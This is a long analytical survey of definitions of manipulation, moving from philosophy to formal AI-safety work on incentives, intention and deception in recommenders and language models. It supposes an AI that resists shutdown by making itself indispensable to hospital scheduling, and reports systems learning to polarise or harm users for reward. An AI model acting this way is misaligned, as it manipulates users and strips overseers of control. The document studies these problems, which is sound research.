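Noggle argues in his book *Manipulation* (2025) that inducing mistakes is what all ordinary manipulation has in common. He sets out the four main elements of this view, the Mistake Account, in a paper for the *Journal of Practical Ethics* (2026). A trick makes someone adopt a faulty belief, desire or emotion. Pressure makes someone choose akratically, or against their own better judgment. The boy who is mocked for not smoking thinks that smoking is worse than an evening of mockery, but he smokes because the mockery is happening now.

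Nagging shows how much depends on this claim. Suppose that buying the phone would put the parent to 10 units of trouble and expense, and that enduring the rest of the nagging would be 6 units of trouble. Buying the phone is then a mistake. If enduring the nagging would instead be 12 units of trouble, buying the phone is sensible. So on the Mistake Account, the nagging is no longer manipulation once the teenager nags hard enough. Noggle could say that the harsher nagging is coercion, but that is a strong word for asking for a phone.

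Cohen makes a similar objection with an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Your partner wants to go camping and you don't. While you discuss it, your partner calls out, "Hey kids! Who wants to go on a camping trip?" The children cheer, and you correctly judge that going is now better than disappointing them. Your partner has manipulated you, even though you have been perfectly rational.

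One might reply that the partner manipulated the situation rather than your mind. Joel Rudinow, who wrote one of the first philosophical papers on manipulation, describes a man who tricks a police officer into taking him to a psychiatric ward by pretending to be suicidal. The psychiatrist sees through him, but hospital rules oblige her to admit him, so he gets his way without deceiving her. Noggle's original account covered only influence on the person, not their situation. But the line is hard to draw, because someone who threatens to end a friendship changes the other person's options, yet this kind of emotional blackmail also seems to work directly on the mind.

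Some of Cohen's other counterexamples are weaker. In one, a beggar follows a family until they enter a shop that sells expensive chocolates, then asks the father for money in front of his children. The father gives, and his gift fits his own values. Cohen says the beggar manipulates the father even though the father makes no mistake. But one might think the beggar just picked a good moment, and people are probably less sure about this case than about guilt trips.

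Causing someone to make a mistake may also not be enough for manipulation. In one example, Smith is in a bad mood and doesn't want to talk, so he lies to a passer-by who asks for directions, saying "No clue!" when he knows the way. Noggle's view implies that all deception is manipulation, but Cohen denies that Smith is manipulating her, because he takes no interest in how she thinks and has no plan for her. The medieval philosopher Maimonides wrote that teachers must sometimes give a beginner an inaccurate account of a hard idea to make an easier one clear. A rule against deliberately causing false beliefs would forbid this, although the teacher hardly seems manipulative. Noggle could reply that the teacher is trying to improve the pupil's understanding overall, but then a specification has to say over what period to judge an influence.

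### Pressure short of coercion

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King modeled manipulation on pressure in a 1986 book on informed consent. They describe a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced the drug is the best course, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. The doctor hasn't persuaded the patient, but he hasn't used force either, since refusing would be awkward but possible. Faden, Beauchamp and King classify such cases, which fall between persuasion and coercion, as manipulation.

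Guilt trips and nagging fit this model well. Subliminal adverts and the valet's photos don't, because neither the audience nor the billionaire feels any pressure. These counterexamples are a smaller problem than they seem, since most philosophers who write about manipulative pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

Even so, the amount of pressure doesn't separate manipulation from coercion. In one of Cohen's examples, a gang member says he'll beat you up unless you hand over your shoes. A rich man who enjoys toying with people offers you a million dollars for them. The offer may be much harder to refuse than the threat, but only the threat is coercion. Mild pressure isn't always manipulative either. A library that charges a small fine for late books puts pressure on its borrowers, but no one thinks it manipulates them.

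### Manipulation without intention

Most of these definitions refer to the influencer's intentions. Gorin's manipulator acts "deliberately", Renzo's interferes "intentionally", and Noggle's original definition includes the word "attempt". Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, objects that standard accounts presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude, but nobody can identify one in many cases where algorithms choose what people see online.

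Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) describes how manipulation can arise without intent. A web designer who only wants a good page uses software that shows two versions to different visitors and automatically keeps the one that works better. After enough rounds, the site may have a layout that exploits its visitors, although no human chose it for that reason and the software contains no model of human weakness.

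Even among people, manipulation may not need a conscious plan. Kate Manne's example is Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and it seems plausible to call this manipulative even though Joan doesn't consciously intend it. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to want someone to do something and be reckless about how one gets them to do it.

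Klenk's *(Online) manipulation* builds a theory on a similar idea, that manipulation is careless influence. His later *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) defines it as influence that aims at a particular goal by a method whose use isn't explained by the purpose of revealing reasons. On this definition, influence isn't manipulative if the influencer used the method because it showed people something relevant to their choice, but it is manipulative if the influencer used the method only because it worked, even if nobody meant any harm.

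A machine can meet this definition without having a mind. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* requires that an influence be non-accidental, but not that it be intentional, and explains non-accidental influence in terms of what a system optimises for. The web designer's software picked the layout because it sold more, so under this definition the software manipulated the visitors. The definition also distinguishes an honest valet from a scheming one who picks the same photos.

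But the definition covers a lot of harmless influence. People smile at clerks and dress up for interviews because it works, and few of them are trying to reveal a reason. Similarly, if a chatbot trained on users' approval gives a clear and accurate explanation because such explanations tend to earn approval, its answer seems to count as manipulation, however helpful it is. If the users approved of the explanation because it gave them good reasons, the purpose of revealing reasons might explain the answer after all, but then whether the answer is manipulation depends on what the users were rewarding. Developers can look at the training objective but can't always tell which features of a good answer it rewarded.

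*Manipulation, injustice, and technology* focuses on what it takes to be manipulated, rather than what it takes to manipulate. It argues that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it, so people can be manipulated by technology that has neither agency nor intentions. A developer who adopted this definition would first have to specify injustice.

### Cohen's cluster of features

Cohen gives up on finding one feature that all manipulation shares. Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation*, treats it as a cluster concept, with ten criteria of which none is necessary. They are:

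- the kind of intention behind the influence, and how intense it is
- whether the influencer gets into the person's head, and whether he exploits a psychological vulnerability there
- whether the influence bypasses or subverts rational control
- how far it lacks transparency
- its effect on the person
- whether it is for the influencer's own sake, and whether it makes the person a pawn in a larger plan
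- how little one would expect such influence in the situation

The more of these features an influence has, the closer it comes to a typical case of manipulation. The mother's guilt trip has several, although she isn't hiding anything. The employer exploits a human weakness, inertia, but for the staff's own good and in a way many of them would expect.

No formula adds up the criteria. According to Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, people perceive that an influence has crossed the threshold when it seems to them like operating a machine. This likeness explains why people often talk about pushing someone's buttons. It also explains Cohen's verdict on grumpy Smith, who brushes the passer-by off and has no interest in operating her.

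Cohen defends this approach by arguing that every definition uses the wrong criterion in some cases. Some definitions define manipulation by the process of influence, and he thinks they fail because a process can be faultless and still manipulative. For example, someone can present a valid proof knowing that the listener won't follow it and will be too embarrassed to say so. Others define it by the outcome, and he thinks these fail because people can manipulate someone into a fitting state of mind. A person who has done real wrong ought to feel guilty, but a neighbour who rubs it in can still be manipulating them.

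A theory with ten optional criteria and no weights will fit more cases than one with a single condition, since it rules out much less. It also leaves the hardest part, weighing the criteria, to human perception. Someone could try to estimate the weights from people's judgments, but the resulting model would be a learned substitute for a definition. Cohen doesn't think manipulation is typically bad. He counts putting an insecure person at ease by non-rational means as manipulation, and he considers such influence essential to social life. An AI that avoided everything in his cluster would therefore be rather cold toward people.

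### How the theories handle the six cases

Applying each theory's wording to the six cases gives the following results. Some of its defenders would no doubt disagree with particular entries.

| Theory | Subliminal advert | Guilt trip | Nagging | Smoking warning | Default option | Selective true facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ordinary judgment* | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed | Yes |
| Bypasses deliberation entirely | Yes | No | No | No | Unclear | No |
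| Fails to track reasons (Gorin) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Interferes with responding to reasons (Renzo) | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Hidden influence | Yes | No | No | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Trickery | Yes | Yes | No | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Pressure short of coercion | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Mistake Account | Yes | Yes | If akratic | No | Unclear | Yes |
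| Means not chosen to reveal reasons (Klenk) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on why the ministry chose the photo | Yes | Yes |
| Cluster of features (Cohen) | Strongly | Strongly | Somewhat | Barely | Slightly | Strongly |

The default option is "unclear" in so many rows partly because the theories use disputed terms. Noggle and Cohen, for example, disagree about a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level. Noggle says the diners respond to something irrelevant, so the arrangement tricks them. Cohen answers that taking the salad in front of you is sensible when your lunch break is short. They can agree on every fact about the diners and still disagree about whether anyone made a mistake, because they have different standards of good reasoning.

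The Mistake Account comes closest to ordinary judgment among the theories that offer a definition. Philosophers built these theories with familiar examples in mind, so this is weak evidence that the account would do well on unfamiliar ones. It also faces the same problem that Armstrong raised about values, since a developer would need a standard for what counts as a mistake.

An AI that is forbidden to induce mistakes can also optimise by changing people's circumstances until the choice it is optimising for is no longer a mistake, as the partner did with the camping trip. For example, an AI that is trying to avoid being switched off might take over so much of a hospital's scheduling that switching it off would endanger patients, and then tell its overseers so. They would rightly leave it running. The AI wouldn't have tricked them, threatened them or made them act against their better judgment,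 but a developer who wanted to keep control of the system would have good reason to object.

### One prohibition or several?

Trickery and pressure together account for all five cases in the table that people mostly judge alike, including the smoking warning, which both correctly exclude. This suggests defining manipulation as trickery or pressure. Rudinow took this approach in 1978. He first defined manipulation as influence by deception, by pressure or by playing on a supposed weakness. He then dropped the general reference to pressure because he thought that pressure is manipulative only when it targets such a weakness. His revised definition excludes the library's fines but still includes the mother's use of guilt, because she knows that guilt works on her daughter.

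Noggle objects that a definition joining two kinds of manipulation with "or" doesn't explain why both are manipulation. He thinks we should accept that there are two irreducibly different kinds only after looking hard for something they share. Cardiff University's post adds a practical worry about longer lists, which is that trying to be transparent may conflict with trying to prevent harm, leaving designers without clear instructions.

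Developers don't need to share the first concern. They could write one prohibition on inducing beliefs, desires and emotions that don't fit the facts, and another on exploiting weaknesses to wear down someone's resistance. Each would be easier to test than a single rule about manipulation, and each could have its own threshold. The practical worry is more serious, but it mostly arises when the list includes positive duties such as disclosure. The two prohibitions would rarely conflict, because an AI can usually obey both by not trying to influence the person's choice. But they wouldn't cover influence that neither tricks someone nor exploits a weakness, such as taking over the hospital's scheduling.

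Patricia Greenspan describes manipulation as a hybrid of coercion and deception. Many manipulators combine the two. A boy who wants a friend to smoke might threaten him with the group's scorn and exaggerate how severe it would be. But if manipulation required both, neither the threat alone nor misdirection alone would count. The account could be right about typical cases, but it would make a poor prohibition, because an AI could use either method freely as long as it avoided the other.

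Philosophers who think of manipulation as inducing faulty mental states disagree about whose standards determine what is faulty. Suppose a man sincerely believes that flying on Friday the 13th is deadly, and he terrifies his friend into missing a flight. Her fear is appropriate by his standards but not by any reasonable standard. Barnhill suggests that people's use of "manipulation" is inconsistent on this point. If she is right, testing definitions against ordinary usage won't settle the question, and whoever writes the specification has to choose a standard.

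If manipulation is judged by the influencer's standards, an AI with sincere but distorted views about what is frightening or desirable can't manipulate anyone by spreading them. If it is judged by the objective standard, the AI can break the rule through an honest error, and it can comply reliably only if it knows which beliefs and feelings are right. A developer might again use two rules. The AI would never try to induce a state of mind that it considers faulty, and people would separately check how its influence affects users, whatever the AI thinks of that influence.

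Some philosophers go further and deny that any definition can work, even one with an "or" in it. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that "manipulation" suffers from what she calls combinatorial vagueness. Manipulation is connected with deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, unethical conduct and several other features, but none of them is necessary or sufficient for it. Cohen's theory is a much more developed version of this view.

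The evidence that manipulation has no single definition is a fairly short record of failed attempts to define it, so it would be early to conclude that the search has failed. Philosophers began publishing papers on the meaning of manipulation only in the 1970s, and Cohen could find just one earlier philosophical monograph in English that attempted a general account. De Marco and Davies, in *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, announced a debate between Noggle and Cohen in 2026, with commentaries by other philosophers to follow in March 2027.

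Even if Ackerman and Cohen are right, manipulation could still be specified in the sense that matters to developers. A definition by necessary and sufficient conditions is one kind of specification, but a machine could also apply a graded concept to new cases if someone could state how the concept's features combine. But Cohen also holds, beyond Ackerman's view, that perception settles which combinations count, which makes it doubtful that anyone could state how they combine.

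Others think a precise definition is unnecessary for many purposes. Barnhill suggests finding the feature that made someone complain of manipulation, and asking whether influence with that feature is a problem. Sophie Gibert argues that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right, so a developer who followed her would list those rights and leave manipulation out. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes a legal right against certain forms of manipulation, and thinks an approximate definition is enough to identify the forms governments should regulate.

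Under Sunstein's earlier working definition, an effort to influence a choice is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. He thinks it proper that "sufficiently" leaves some ambiguity. Cohen points out that what counts as sufficient depends on prevailing norms, which vary with the relationship and the situation. A court can apply such a word because judges know those norms and can decide each case as it comes up. A developer who gave the same definition to an AI would be relying on the AI to identify the norms as well as a judge does, and to have no incentive to interpret "sufficiently" in its own favor.

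## Can manipulation be defined by an AI's incentives and intentions?

An AI's incentives are easier to study than the norms of a relationship, because developers choose the reward and can often work out in advance what would raise it. Carroll and colleagues, whose 2023 survey found existing notions of manipulation too vague to implement, describe the possible definitions along four axes:

- *Incentives.* Changing a person's behaviour, beliefs, preferences or state of mind would raise the reward that the system receives in training.
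- *Intent.* The system reliably acts on such an incentive, as if it were reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.
- *Covertness.* The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change him.
- *Harm.* The influence leaves the person worse off.

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* quotes a definition from the same researchers that combines the first three. Under this definition, a system is manipulative if it "acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a human" and does so intentionally and covertly.

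The survey doesn't recommend any combination of the axes, because they cause problems whether a definition includes them or not. A definition that leaves out intent would count a system as a manipulator even if it used a manipulative tactic only once, while trying random actions in training. But researchers have no agreed way to measure intent. Covertness is a matter of degree, and people can be unaware of different things. A viewer may know that software picks his videos without knowing how it was trained or what it has learned about him, and it is unclear which kind of ignorance matters. Including harm requires deciding which changes to a person's beliefs and wishes are bad, and people disagree about that, partly for political reasons.

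Some researchers avoid the last problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues reply that software which chooses the order of maths exercises to help pupils learn would then be manipulating them, and that it would be useless if it stopped trying to influence them.

### Finding an incentive in a diagram

Suppose a recommender shows a viewer two videos and earns a point for every minute he watches. It chooses the first video, either a news report or a rant, but not the second. He would watch the report for 6 minutes and the rant for 5. But the rant makes him angry, so he then watches the second video for 9 minutes instead of 6. Showing the rant therefore earns 14 points in total and showing the report earns 12, although he likes the report better.

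A causal influence diagram represents this situation as a graph. A square represents the agent's decision, circles other variables, and diamonds the utility the agent is trained to increase. Arrows show what affects what. Here one arrow runs from the choice of video to the viewer's mood, and another from his mood to the time he spends on the second video.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to define an *instrumental control incentive*. An agent has one over a variable $X$ if its effect on $X$, taken apart from everything else it does, makes a difference to its utility. Formally, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$ there is some decision $d$ such that

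$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}\mid \mathbf{pa}]\neq\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U\mid \mathbf{pa}].$$

A policy is a rule for choosing, $\mathbf{pa}$ is what the agent observes when it chooses, and $U$ is its utility. $U_{X_d}$ is the utility the agent would get if it still did what it actually does but $X$ took the value that $d$ would have produced. In the example, the recommender follows the best policy by showing the rant, and gets a utility of 14. If the viewer watched the rant but kept the calm mood that the report would have left him in, the recommender would get 5 + 6 = 11. Because the two utilities differ, the recommender has a control incentive over his mood.

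Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through $X$ to the utility. Developers can check for a path without knowing any of the payoffs, but a path shows only that some payoffs would create an incentive. If angry viewers also watched for 6 minutes, the incentive would disappear even though the path remained.

The diagram shows how much a system's incentives depend on the period over which it earns its reward. A recommender that earned points only for the first video would have no path to its reward through the viewer's mood, and would show him the report. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2023 that several large platforms seemed to be considering a switch to longer-term measures of engagement, partly to get rid of clickbait. In this example, though, earning reward over a longer period is what gives the recommender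 an incentive to show the rant.

### Incentives that do not match manipulation

A system can have an incentive to manipulate but not act on it, for example because it had too little data to learn that manipulation would increase its reward. Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, accounted for this when they simulated a recommender to see whether it would learn to shift its users' politics. They used Q-learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. They avoided the version that uses a neural network because it might have settled on a safe policy even when a manipulative one would have scored higher. The trained recommender exploited its influence over every type of user except centrists, whose views it had no discernible power to change.

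*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a similar simulation, in which a recommender trained over a million episodes first built up users' engagement and then showed them extreme content. The users' beliefs ended up clustered around −0.8 and 0.8 on a political scale. The recommender was least successful with users in the centre. It drove away nearly half of them, but could still move at least half to one extreme or the other.

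The users in both simulations were programs whose opinions changed according to rules that researchers had written. The results therefore show that ordinary reward-seeking training can find a manipulative strategy when one exists, but they are weak evidence of how easily real people's politics would shift. The chatbot in Micah Carroll's 2024 talk, which learned from thumbs-up ratings to harm particular vulnerable users, more closely resembles current systems. Like the recommender that gave up on centrists, it behaved harmfully where doing so increased its reward. A developer who tested such a chatbot on typical users could easily miss this behaviour.

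An incentive to influence people can also be harmless. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) describes a lecturer who wants her students to do well in a test and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. Her decision affects attendance, which affects their results, so she has a control incentive over attendance, but few people would call her a manipulator for that reason.

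Manipulation also doesn't require an incentive. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system with random initial settings could, by a very unlikely chance, behave as manipulatively as possible. More realistically, a language model that learns to predict text from novels and websites will learn some manipulative tactics by imitation. Its training rewards accurate prediction, and the effect of its words on readers doesn't change that reward. Carroll and colleagues still expect incentives to cause a significant share of the manipulation that AI systems learn, so removing those incentives would be worthwhile even though they are a poor way to define manipulation.

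### Defining intention

Intention might distinguish the incentives a system acts on from the ones it ignores. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) start from the idea that an agent intends to affect something if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that thing. To test this, they fix the thing at the value the agent's action gives it, whatever the agent does, and check whether some other action would then be at least as good.

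Suppose the viewer will be angry whatever the recommender shows him. The report now earns 15 points and the rant still earns 14, so the recommender no longer has a reason to show the rant. By this test, the recommender intended to affect his mood.

| What happens | First video | Second video | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report, viewer calm | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Rant, viewer angry | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Rant, but viewer stays calm (test for an incentive) | 5 | 6 | 11 |
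| Report, but viewer angry anyway (test for an intention) | 6 | 9 | 15 |

The test is harder to apply when an agent has two reasons for acting and either would be enough. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine Louis, who plants a bomb to kill two people and gains 50 units of utility from each death. If one victim were going to die anyway, he would still plant the bomb to kill the other, so testing each death separately would imply that he intended neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if all were fixed regardless of what he did, would leave him no reason to plant the bomb. They count him as intending to affect every outcome in that set.

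They then need to specify which result the agent intended. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but she does not intend the patient's death, even if the patient dies. They propose that the agent intends whichever possible result is best for the agent.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a case that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition gets wrong. In a version adapted to the recommender example, the viewer sometimes falls asleep with the app running, whatever he has watched, and the second video then counts as 60 minutes of viewing. Because 60 minutes is the best possible result, the definition implies that the recommender intends those 60 minutes, which it cannot influence, but not the 9 minutes it gets by making him angry.

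Criminal law suggests a different approach. According to Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, an agent directly intends a result if four conditions hold:

1. It could have acted otherwise.
2. It can observe or infer the result.
3. It foresees that its action can cause the result.
4. It wants the result, or it had an alternative that it foresaw would be less likely to cause it.

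If the recommender can infer and predict moods, it meets all four conditions for the viewer's anger. But the second half of the last condition is too broad. Suppose the recommender also predicts that the rant will start an argument at the viewer's dinner table, which has no effect on how long he watches. Because it could have shown the report instead, the definition counts it as directly intending the argument too.

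Ashton doesn't want to treat all side effects this way. He says that someone who has a rotten tooth pulled intends the pain only "obliquely", because she foresees it as nearly certain but doesn't want it. Yet his fourth condition implies that she intends the pain directly, since she could have stayed at home. He defends the condition as a description of what courts do, because they cannot directly observe what a man who fires a loaded gun at someone's head intends. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) distinguishes the two kinds of intent by adding a separate definition of oblique intent to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's framework. An AI that knew its flattery would make a user dependent on it, but gained nothing from the dependence, would have oblique intent at most.

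Ward and colleagues keep the question "what if this were going to happen anyway?" but ask it only about circumstances in which the agent makes a difference. An agent with policy $\pi$ intends the outcomes $Y$ in a set of circumstances $W$ if some alternative policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\leq\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\right]$$

and no smaller choice of $Y$ or $W$ would do. The right-hand side is what the alternative would earn if the outcomes $Y$ stayed as $\pi$ would have made them, but only in the circumstances $W$. When the viewer is asleep, the second video runs for 60 minutes under either policy. Fixing that outcome changes nothing, so the smallest set leaves it out, and the recommender intends only the 9 minutes it gets when he is awake.

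A weakness of both this definition and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's is that the verdict depends on which alternatives are compared. Suppose the only alternative is a duller rant, which the viewer would watch for 4 minutes and which would make him just as angry, earning 13 points. Guaranteeing his anger wouldn't improve that score, because he would be angry anyway. Guaranteeing that he watches the first video for 5 minutes would raise it to 14. By this definition, the recommender therefore intended the extra minute but not the anger. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intentions depend on the comparison, and suggest comparing an action with doing nothing, with what people expected, or with the morally right choice. That is reasonable advice for a philosopher, but it gives a company auditing its own product a lot of freedom to choose a favorable comparison.

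### Testing for intention from outside

All of these definitions refer to what the agent believes, which is hard to determine from a neural network. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which researchers bring about the outcome themselves and see whether the system changes what it does. Ward and colleagues prove that this version agrees with their main definition if the system would find the best policy in any altered situation and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

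The researchers tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, after telling it to get a user to say "banana". When asked about breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but kept hinting if the user had mentioned an apple. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" and not "apple", which matches the instruction it was given.

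The test worked less well in another case. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, and it did. When the user repeated the request and added "I already know how to make C-4", it refused. Its behaviour changed once the user had the knowledge, so by the test it had originally intended to teach the user how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the substance. Or it may have understood them all along, and the remark made it give more weight to avoiding harm. On either explanation, the remark gave the model new information, when it was supposed only to establish that the user already knew how to make C-4.

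The same difficulty would affect tests for manipulation. In the 2026 experiment by Giannouris and colleagues, language models slanted their summaries when they worked for an institution with a goal, which shows that the goal affected what they wrote. To find out whether the models intended to win customers, researchers could tell them that the customer had already signed and see whether the slant disappeared. But a model might also have good reasons to write differently for an existing customer, such as having more to say about how to cancel.

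### Defining deception

Ward and three of the same colleagues had already used intention to define deception in a 2023 paper. The setting was a structural causal game, which is roughly a causal influence diagram with more than one agent. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition, agent $S$ deceives agent $T$ about a proposition if:

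1. $S$ intentionally causes $T$'s decision.
2. $T$ believes the proposition, and it is false.
3. $S$ does not believe it.

Belief is defined here by behaviour, so an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had seen that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had seen that the proposition was false.

Suppose the rant falsely claims that the government is about to close the viewer's local hospital. He watches the second video for 9 minutes, and would have watched for 6 if he had known the truth. The recommender intended the extra minutes. It would have shown the rant whether or not the claim was true, so it has no belief about the hospital. It therefore counts as deceiving him, which seems right. But if the hospital really is about to close, he has no false belief, so the recommender hasn't deceived him, and a ban on deception wouldn't affect it even though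 it makes him just as angry for the same reason.

Some cases that aren't deception also satisfy the definition. Suppose a woman wants company and asks a friend to come for a walk. He has misread the forecast and comes because he thinks it will stay dry; he would have stayed at home if he had known it would rain. She hasn't thought about the weather and would go out in any case. She intentionally caused his decision, he has a false belief that affects it, and she doesn't share that belief. By the definition she has deceived him about the weather, although his mistake had nothing to do with her. Sahbane and colleagues describe deception informally as intentionally causing a false belief, but the first condition of their formal definition requires only that $S$ cause the decision.

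Requiring $S$ to cause the belief as well would probably fix this. Fixing the definitions of intention so that they define manipulation is harder.

### Anger and curiosity

Suppose the first video is a slow documentary about the stars instead of the rant. The viewer watches it for 5 minutes, becomes curious, and therefore watches the second video for 9 minutes. Every number in the table stays the same. The recommender has the same control incentive over his mood, and it intends to make him curious in the same sense that it intended to make him angry. He may be just as unaware of what it is doing.

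Many people would say that the recommender with the rant manipulates him and the one with the documentary does not. A definition based only on incentives, intentions and covertness cannot make this distinction, because the two cases differ only in which mood the recommender produces. The distinction has to come from the fourth axis, harm, the one that most obviously depends on values.

One could insist that both recommenders manipulate him, since the only goal of each is to get more of his time. Klenk's definition supports that answer, because it counts influence as manipulative if its purpose is not to reveal reasons. A developer who accepts this definition needs no view about harm, but must also accept that a schoolteacher who starts a lesson with a joke to hold the class's attention is manipulating the class.

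### An AI that doesn't care what people end up wanting

Perhaps developers could avoid having to distinguish good influence from bad by building an AI that has no incentive to influence how people change. Everitt and colleagues propose a version of this for recommenders. Developers would reward the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, rather than for actual clicks.

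In the example, the second video would always score 6, the number of minutes a calm viewer would spend on it. The rant then earns 11 points and the report 12, so the recommender shows the report. The recommender is still rewarded for choosing videos the viewer likes. But the prediction has to describe the viewer as he was before the first video. If the model learned from people who had just watched rants, it would predict 9 minutes, which would restore the incentive to show the rant. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if it were shown on its own.

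The redesign removes the incentive to make him angry, but he could still end up angry. If he would watch the rant for 7 minutes, the recommender would show it for that reason alone. The redesign also removes good incentives. The documentary now earns 11 points, like the rant, so he never becomes curious about the stars.

Sahbane and colleagues ran into the second problem in a pair of small games. In the first, an army is strong with a probability of 0.9, and only the army knows whether it is. It gains 2 if the enemy doesn't attack, and 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The enemy wants to attack only a weak army, and takes a retreat as a sign of weakness. An army that always defends gains 2.9 on average, while one that honestly retreats when weak gains 2.8, so the army does better by bluffing. When the researchers trained the army as if its behaviour had no effect on the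 enemy's decision, it learned to be honest.

In the second game, one agent sees a number from 0 to 2 and sends a signal to another agent, who has to guess the number. The first agent usually gains from a correct guess, but one time in ten it gains more from a particular wrong guess. It can earn something only by informing the other agent. When the researchers cut the link between the signal and the guess during training, the first agent learned nothing, because no signal was better than any other.

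A different method, called shielding, produced honest and useful behaviour in both games. It checks each new policy against the definition of deception and rejects any that fail. But the indifferent AI was supposed to make such a definition unnecessary. Shielding also needed a safe policy to start from, and it checked every possible situation, which is feasible only in very small games.

The second game is a simple example of Byrnes's objection that an AI can't teach people anything unfamiliar unless it cares whether they understand. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* rejects the proposal that an AI may change what people want by informing them, so long as it didn't choose the information for that purpose. Byrnes thinks the proposal fits ordinary intuitions about manipulation well and "has a lot going for it". But he thinks the most important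 use of advanced AI is to discover important truths, including how to make AI safe, and explain them to people.

An obvious compromise is to give an AI incentives to influence what people believe but not what they want. A maths tutor could be rewarded when a pupil solves equations, and gain nothing if he decides to become a mathematician. This seems workable because a pupil's grasp of algebra is fairly separate from his ambitions. Beliefs and desires are much harder to separate for an adviser who has found a dangerous fault in a company's new product. The adviser knows that once the directors understand the fault, most of them will no longer want to launch the product, so Byrnes's point that beliefs and desires are entangled applies here.

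Ward and colleagues' definition partly answers him. Suppose the directors were going to cancel the launch anyway. An adviser who wanted them to understand the fault would still explain it, whereas one who wanted to stop the launch would no longer bother. An AI can therefore intend people to understand something and merely foresee what they will then want. The definition separates two motives that look the same from outside, but it doesn't show how to train an AI that has only the first. It also fails if the AI has a stake in the decision for another reason, such as that the product would replace it.

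Indifference therefore suits systems that people have little to learn from. A video recommender that is indifferent to its viewers' curiosity is worse in some ways, but most people could accept that. But alignment researchers worry most about AI systems whose advice people would need in order to make up their minds.

### Looking for beliefs and preferences inside the AI

Each of these proposals assumes that someone can draw the diagram. "Mood", "belief" and "preference" have to be separate circles before a developer can cut the path through one and leave the others intact. Carroll and colleagues warn that an AI's ontology, the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world, may have no clear boundaries between a person's preferences, their beliefs and the AI itself.

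People's own concepts don't clearly separate beliefs from preferences either. A man who learns how pigs live on factory farms might stop wanting bacon. A diagram could represent this as a change in his beliefs, with his underlying preference for avoiding cruelty unchanged, or as a change in his preferences about food. If an AI may change beliefs but not preferences, whether it may tell him about the farms depends on which diagram the modeller chooses.

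Researchers have sometimes found familiar concepts inside neural networks. Carroll and colleagues cite game-playing agents whose internal activity tracked whether their flag had been captured, and language models that learned to represent the state of a game board from written lists of moves. Flags and boards are easy cases because researchers can check the network's representation against the game itself. They have no similar way to check whether a network has correctly separated a person's beliefs from his preferences.

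The mismatch creates a loophole in definitions of intention that depend on the agent's own view of the world. Ward and colleagues discuss another Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He did not intend to kill the man he hit, because he believed the pedestrian was someone else. Now suppose the recommender has no concept of anger, only an internal pattern that predicts long viewing times. It shows rants because they produce the pattern. People would recognise the pattern as anger, but the recommender doesn't, just as Louis didn't recognise his uncle, so a rule against intending to make people angry might not apply to it.

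The behavioural test partly gets round this. Researchers could give the recommender viewers who are already angry and see whether it switches to the report, without knowing how it represents their mood. But they would need to change the viewers' anger and nothing else that the recommender responds to, and Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the test relies on the observers and the system sharing a causal model. Carroll and colleagues add that an AI's planning may influence people's minds without looking like an attempt to do so, and that it may be impossible to translate reliably between its ontology and ours. Byrnes expects more capable systems to have concepts that match the world more closely than everyday psychology does. If he is right, better AI could make the translation harder.

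## Can manipulation be defined by what a person would otherwise have wanted?

One could study the person an AI influences instead of the AI's incentives and intentions. This approach compares what she values after the AI acts with a baseline, what she would have valued without the influence, and counts the difference as manipulation. It avoids having to work out what the AI intended, but still requires measuring what she values.

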